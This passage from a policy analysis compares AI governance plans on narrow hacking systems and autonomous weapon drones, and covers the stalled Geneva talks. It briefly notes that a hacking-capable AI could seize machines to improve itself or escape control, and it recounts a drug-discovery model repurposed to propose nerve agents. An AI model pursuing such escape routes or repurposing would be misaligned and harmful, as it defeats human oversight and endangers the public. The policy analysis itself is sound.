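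ControlAI's other rules could cover that case. Its campaign plan gives hacking as an example of a dangerous capability, so the ban on unbounded AI would require a safety case for a system that finds flaws. A system built on a licensed model would also need an application licence, and its developer shouldn't get automatic approval if the surrounding software makes the model much better at hacking. None of ControlAI's papers contains an exemption for defenders, so they would depend on the regulator understanding their work.

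### What the bans would stop

The draft treaty would not restrict a small specialised system, but it could do more about hacking than about biology. Most of the recent progress in hacking came from training larger and better general models, which the treaty's training ceiling would stop. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successors solved it every time. If the treaty had come into force after GPT-5.6 Sol and before its successors, it would have prevented that improvement.

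The treaty could not undo the jump now. It would let people keep using existing models, and developers could keep improving the software around them, as Trail of Bits did with models that were never the strongest available. Defenders could do the same, so the treaty would restrict a defensive tool only if it needed a large new model. The treaty would mainly help defenders by giving them time, because they can more easily catch up through patches and secure software once attackers' models have stopped improving.

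Governments would still want hacking systems, partly because the treaty allows cyber action, as a last resort, against facilities building superintelligence. A country that expects to disable a well-guarded data centre will need very good hacking tools, and those tools could also disable a power station.

The Sanders and Casar bill goes much further, because its precursor trait on hacking would ban both the specialised system and GPT-6.2 Astra. The gang's system would be illegal before it was used in an attack, but the hospital's system would be illegal too, and the people testing the hospital's defences could be committing a crime by possessing it.

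The argument that a precursor must be able to lead to superintelligence is weaker for hacking than for virology. An AI that can break into computers could seize the machines it needs to improve itself, so the connection to superintelligence is at least plausible. To defend the argument, one would have to say that a program that can only hack couldn't use the machines to improve itself. This seems right for the test system, but not for a general model that hacks equally well.

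The contest systems are also hard to classify, because they prove that a flaw exists without entering anyone's computer, and a prosecutor might or might not call that an ability to hack. The trait does not distinguish defenders from attackers, and the bill's approval process offers no obvious way around this. Legislators could fix much of the problem by exempting systems that work only with the network owner's consent and licensing the companies that supply them.

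### Hacking as a skill to leave out

Bengio and colleagues advise developers to keep hacking skills out of narrow models because those skills could help a model escape. This would also protect hospitals from criminals who might use the models to hack them, but it wouldn't protect against the misuse of virology.

But it would also rule out a narrow defensive model. A defender could instead use a general Scientist AI to estimate the chance that a piece of code contains a flaw, and leave the repair to a programmer. This would be safer than using an autonomous agent, but slower. The contest systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and a hospital facing an automated attack may not have time to wait for a programmer.

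The guardrail could work better in cybersecurity than in biology, because permission is easier to check. A network's owner can sign a statement allowing a test, and software can verify the signature before releasing an answer, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a biological virus might infect. The check is much less useful for open-source code, because anyone may lawfully study it, and a flaw that a student finds in it also exists in every hospital that runs the same program.

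## Weapons and military use

AI can help someone make a weapon, as the virology model might, or it can be part of the weapon, as it is in the test drone. Most of the plans' warnings about weapons concern criminals or terrorists, whom any government would want to stop. Armed drones usually belong to governments, so a rule about them has to restrain the same authorities that enforce the rest of the plan. Aguirre's essay and the draft treaty contain the most detailed rules of the plans, but they cover military AI only briefly.

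### Trustworthy weapons and human control

Aguirre's requirement that AI in weapons and command systems be trustworthy and secure would, if taken literally, keep today's AI out of weapons, because he says current AI falls short. But he doesn't assign the requirement to a tier, set a test for it or name an authority responsible for it. It comes at the end of a passage in which he urges the American government to launch an "Apollo project" for controllable AI instead of racing towards AGI. The project would develop security features for chips, mathematical proofs that a system has an off-switch, and secure software. These would make a weapon harder to hijack and easier to stop, but wouldn't help it distinguish soldiers from civilians.

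Keep The Future Human also warns against inappropriate automation, which includes using AI for decisions where it is likely to violate moral or legal principles, such as court cases and life-and-death decisions. It proposes applying and extending existing legal frameworks, but Aguirre doesn't specify which laws need extending. He criticises the European Union's AI Act for exempting military AI, so he presumably wants armed forces to follow some rules. His own tiers sort systems by their properties rather than their owners, so they appear to cover armies too.

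The chapter's account of "meaningful human control" is more useful for judging the drone. It requires people to be centrally involved in what a system does and to make the key decisions themselves. If the system acts alone, its makers must guarantee limits on its actions. The drone breaks the rule about key decisions because it chooses whom to attack, but it could partly satisfy the rule about limits. Engineers could build a drone that can't leave a ten-kilometre square or attack more than thirty minutes after launch, and they might prove that its software obeys both limits. Nobody could prove in the same way that it will recognise a surrendering soldier, because surrender has no exact definition in terms of pixels.

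### The test drone in Aguirre's tiers

The drone has strong autonomy, since it attacks without an operator's confirmation, and weak generality, since it only flies and finds targets. Its tier therefore depends on its intelligence, which Aguirre measures by the tasks a system does best. Aguirre notes that AI already races drones better than any human pilot. A drone that flew that well would have two strong properties and belong in RT-2, even if it often mistook ambulances for army trucks. A drone that made the same mistakes but flew less well would belong in RT-1, where its developer wouldn't have to register and might not need a safety case.

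An RT-2 safety case has to show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. That works for a car, whose makers want it to harm nobody, but weapons are meant to cause harm. A regulator would have to count only the harm that the army didn't intend, and would have to add up many small mistakes. If a drone chose the wrong target in 1% of attacks, 10,000 attacks would hit about 100 wrong targets. The total would surely count as major harm, even though each strike might be too small to count by itself.

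The tiers also require approval from national authorities wherever people can use a system. For a weapon, this seems to include the country under attack. Aguirre can't have intended that, which suggests he wrote the tiers with commercial products in mind.

### Lawsuits, licences and compute

Aguirre's plan wouldn't apply strict liability to the drone because it is a narrow system, so the drone's victims would have to bring ordinary lawsuits, which rarely succeed against armed forces. Under international law, one country's courts generally can't hear claims about what another country's forces did in a war. The United States lets people sue it for some kinds of carelessness, but not for combat activities in wartime or injuries suffered abroad.

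Manufacturers have some protection too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Strict liability would change little unless legislators also removed these protections.

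A licensing system depends on the regulator's willingness to refuse licences. For a weapon, the regulator would work for the government that ordered it, and outside auditors would need security clearance from the same government. Internal review still has some value, although a government that is losing a war can relax its own rules. Countries that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether each new weapon would break international law, and a Pentagon directive revised in 2023 called for senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

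Compute thresholds fail for a simpler reason. A drone's software usually has to run on a small chip in the air, because an enemy can jam its radio link, and this keeps the model small. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network from 2015, gives a sense of scale. Training it takes about 2.5 × 10^10 operations per photograph, for 1.28 million photographs and 90 passes through the collection:

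2.5 × 10^10 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP

One H100 chip running at half speed could do this training in under two hours. A targeting system trained with a thousand times as much compute would still fall below the draft treaty's threshold of 10^22 FLOP, the lowest in any of the main plans.

### Armed forces under the draft treaty

The draft treaty binds governments directly, so it avoids some of the problems with civilian law. Its training limits apply to each country's own projects and to companies within its borders. The treaty has no general exemption for armed forces, but it also has no rule on autonomous weapons.

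Larger models would face strict limits. An American weapons laboratory that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would have to show its code and data to the international agency, then get written approval from an on-site Chinese inspector. The agency would also share information about the run with both governments. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the *If Anyone Builds It* version of MIRI's text, would have the agency keep such information to itself unless it found a violation. Under either version, a military laboratory would have a strong reason to stay below 10^22 FLOP, where it would not have to report anything.

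A weapon above 10^24 FLOP would need a special exemption. If Anyone Builds It would require approval from two-thirds of a 15-member council, while the version by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China a veto. Both versions reserve these exemptions for activities that the agency's director considers safe, a standard that fits weapons poorly.

Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence services to resist monitoring of their data centres, so their proposal would let the agency use more automated checks there and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The agency would still have to confirm that nobody was using the chips for prohibited AI work. This is a reasonable compromise for detecting large training runs, but it wouldn't reveal what a small targeting model does.

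The treaty's research rules also permit and encourage "robotics for specific tasks", a description that fits drones. The drafters surely had factory robots in mind, but the rules don't exclude weapons.

The treaty regulates the force countries may use to stop a superintelligence project. They must try sanctions and other measures first unless time is short, explain their aims publicly, and stop once the threat has gone. They may not annex territory, and they must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". These rules would not prevent a country from using autonomous drones to destroy the project's data centre.

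Scher and colleagues offer a better model for weapons in the steps they sketch as one possible path to the treaty. They would build on a 2024 agreement between the United States and China restricting AI control over nuclear weapons. Such a rule reserves a decision for people, so it applies equally to a general model and a simple program that only launches missiles. Later, the two countries would confidentially tell each other every year about the purposes and capabilities of their "high-consequence" AI systems. If that included weapons, each side would at least know roughly what the other had built, although it would have to trust the other's account.

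### The drone under the remaining plans

ControlAI's compute licences would not cover the drone, and only one of its four prohibitions, the ban on unbounded AI, could plausibly apply. Miotti describes dangerous capabilities more broadly, including anything that people consider dangerous or that local law forbids. Killing people without an operator's approval is plainly dangerous, though most countries haven't forbidden their armies to do it. A safety case could be valuable because the manufacturer would have to state before deployment what the drone will and won't attack. But ControlAI also told the White House that narrow AI could safely serve national security, and a regulator who accepted that assurance without question might not ask for a safety case.

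The Sanders and Casar bill would probably not restrict the drone, but its trait on hacking could affect the military by making it illegal for a company to develop a cyberweapon. Whether the government could develop one itself would depend on the wording. American courts usually presume that a law about what a "person" may do doesn't bind the federal government unless Congress makes clear that it does. Since the Pentagon buys much of its software from private companies, a ban that applied only to companies would still hamper the military.

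Bengio's guardrail could help more directly by estimating the chance that a target is a civilian and blocking the strike if that chance is above a set limit. The drone is narrow, which makes this easier, because a guardrail has to match only the abilities of the system it checks. But the army would choose the limit, and could raise it or switch the guardrail off.

### Treaties that prohibit a purpose

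The plans may implicitly rely on older law to cover AI that helps someone make a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to deliver them as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds an amount that fits that purpose.

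Rules like these still apply when technology changes. Unlike a compute threshold, they ban a nerve agent newly designed by an AI just as they ban one from the 1930s, and they ban a drone built to spray it, however little autonomy the drone has.

However, a prohibition based on purpose does little about a tool that can serve two purposes. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment at a small American drug company. The company's software for finding new medicines normally penalised molecules that looked toxic. The researchers made it reward them instead, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents. They didn't make any of the molecules. The experiment needed only a narrow system, which was an ordinary research tool until the researchers changed its goal.

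A model isn't a germ or a chemical, so developing one for honest research doesn't breach the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The conventions bind countries, not developers, but they affect companies through the national laws that members must pass, such as the 1998 American statute that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. Laws against biological and chemical weapons mostly punish people who knowingly make such weapons or help others to. A developer who sells a virology model to a stranger without asking questions may not know that the buyer plans to make a weapon.

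Enforcement is also weakest for biological weapons, where narrow AI is most worrying, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Inspectors do enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, and according to Scher and colleagues, its members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

### The Geneva talks

The test drone carries ordinary explosives, so neither convention covers it. Its owner must obey the general law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

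Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. One of the convention's protocols already bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Scher and colleagues cite this protocol as a precedent for preventing a dangerous new technology, though they note that its wording doesn't stop anyone from testing such a laser. The protocol is an even closer precedent for restricting autonomous drones, because it bans a narrow device for what it does.

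António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in 2026. Before a review conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting them. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* records the level of support halfway through the week. But the convention under review works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

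Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference text was weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer specified whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

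Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that supports a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia for blocking formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the block to Russia. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for more. The two further years of talks could still produce a binding protocol, but Russia and the United States will each keep a veto.

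Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet in large numbers.

### A separate treaty for weapons

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, has campaigned on autonomous weapons for much longer than it has campaigned against AGI. In 2015 it published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2018 it organised a pledge whose signatories promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. ABC News reports that after the Geneva conference Max Tegmark, another of the institute's co-founders, complained that governments had settled for talking "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". This long campaign for a separate treaty probably explains why Aguirre's essay has so little about weapons.

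The institute's two positions partly conflict. Anyone who signed the pledge would have to refuse to build the test drone, but under Aguirre's tiers an army could use it once regulators had approved a safety case. Adding a sentence to the tiers to rule out weapons that choose human targets would remove the conflict.

There are good reasons to regulate weapons in a separate treaty. Rules for weapons have to cover where, when and against whom an army uses them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit where and for how long the others can operate. Inspectors who count chips would do little to verify such rules. Adding them to a treaty against superintelligence would also give the United States, which has resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, another reason to refuse,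 and the treaty can't work without it.

But this division of labour requires someone else to restrict weapons, and governments in Geneva put off even the start of formal negotiations. Restrictions on general AI could also lead armed forces to spend more on narrow weapons, because those would remain legal. Aguirre encourages this to some extent by presenting secure AI tools as a source of national power.

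Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons might miss some dangerous systems. Suppose a program studies surveillance footage and recommends targets, and an officer approves each strike. The program is a passive tool, so it would fall in RT-1 at most under Aguirre's tiers, and the treaty might not cover it because a person makes the final decision. Yet an officer who received 100 recommendations an hour would have only 36 seconds for each. Løvold quotes the head of Stop Killer Robots, whose warning about weapons already on the battlefield includes AI in the "targeting cycle". To protect human judgement, a rule would have to cover the time and information the officer gets, as well as require the officer's approval.

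The civilian plans could also do more than a treaty among governments to keep targeting software from private buyers. Militias and criminals could use such software as easily as an army could, and a treaty affects them only indirectly. Registration, customer checks and limits on publication could make the software harder for them to get, even if armed forces remained exempt.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about autonomous weapons will have to pursue rules outside the convention. After similar frustrations, countries negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The ban made landmines much less acceptable, but five European countries near Russia have recently decided to leave it because they think they may need the weapons. A treaty on autonomous drones would also have to keep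 members who think they may need the weapons, with the added difficulty that an army can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous by changing its software.
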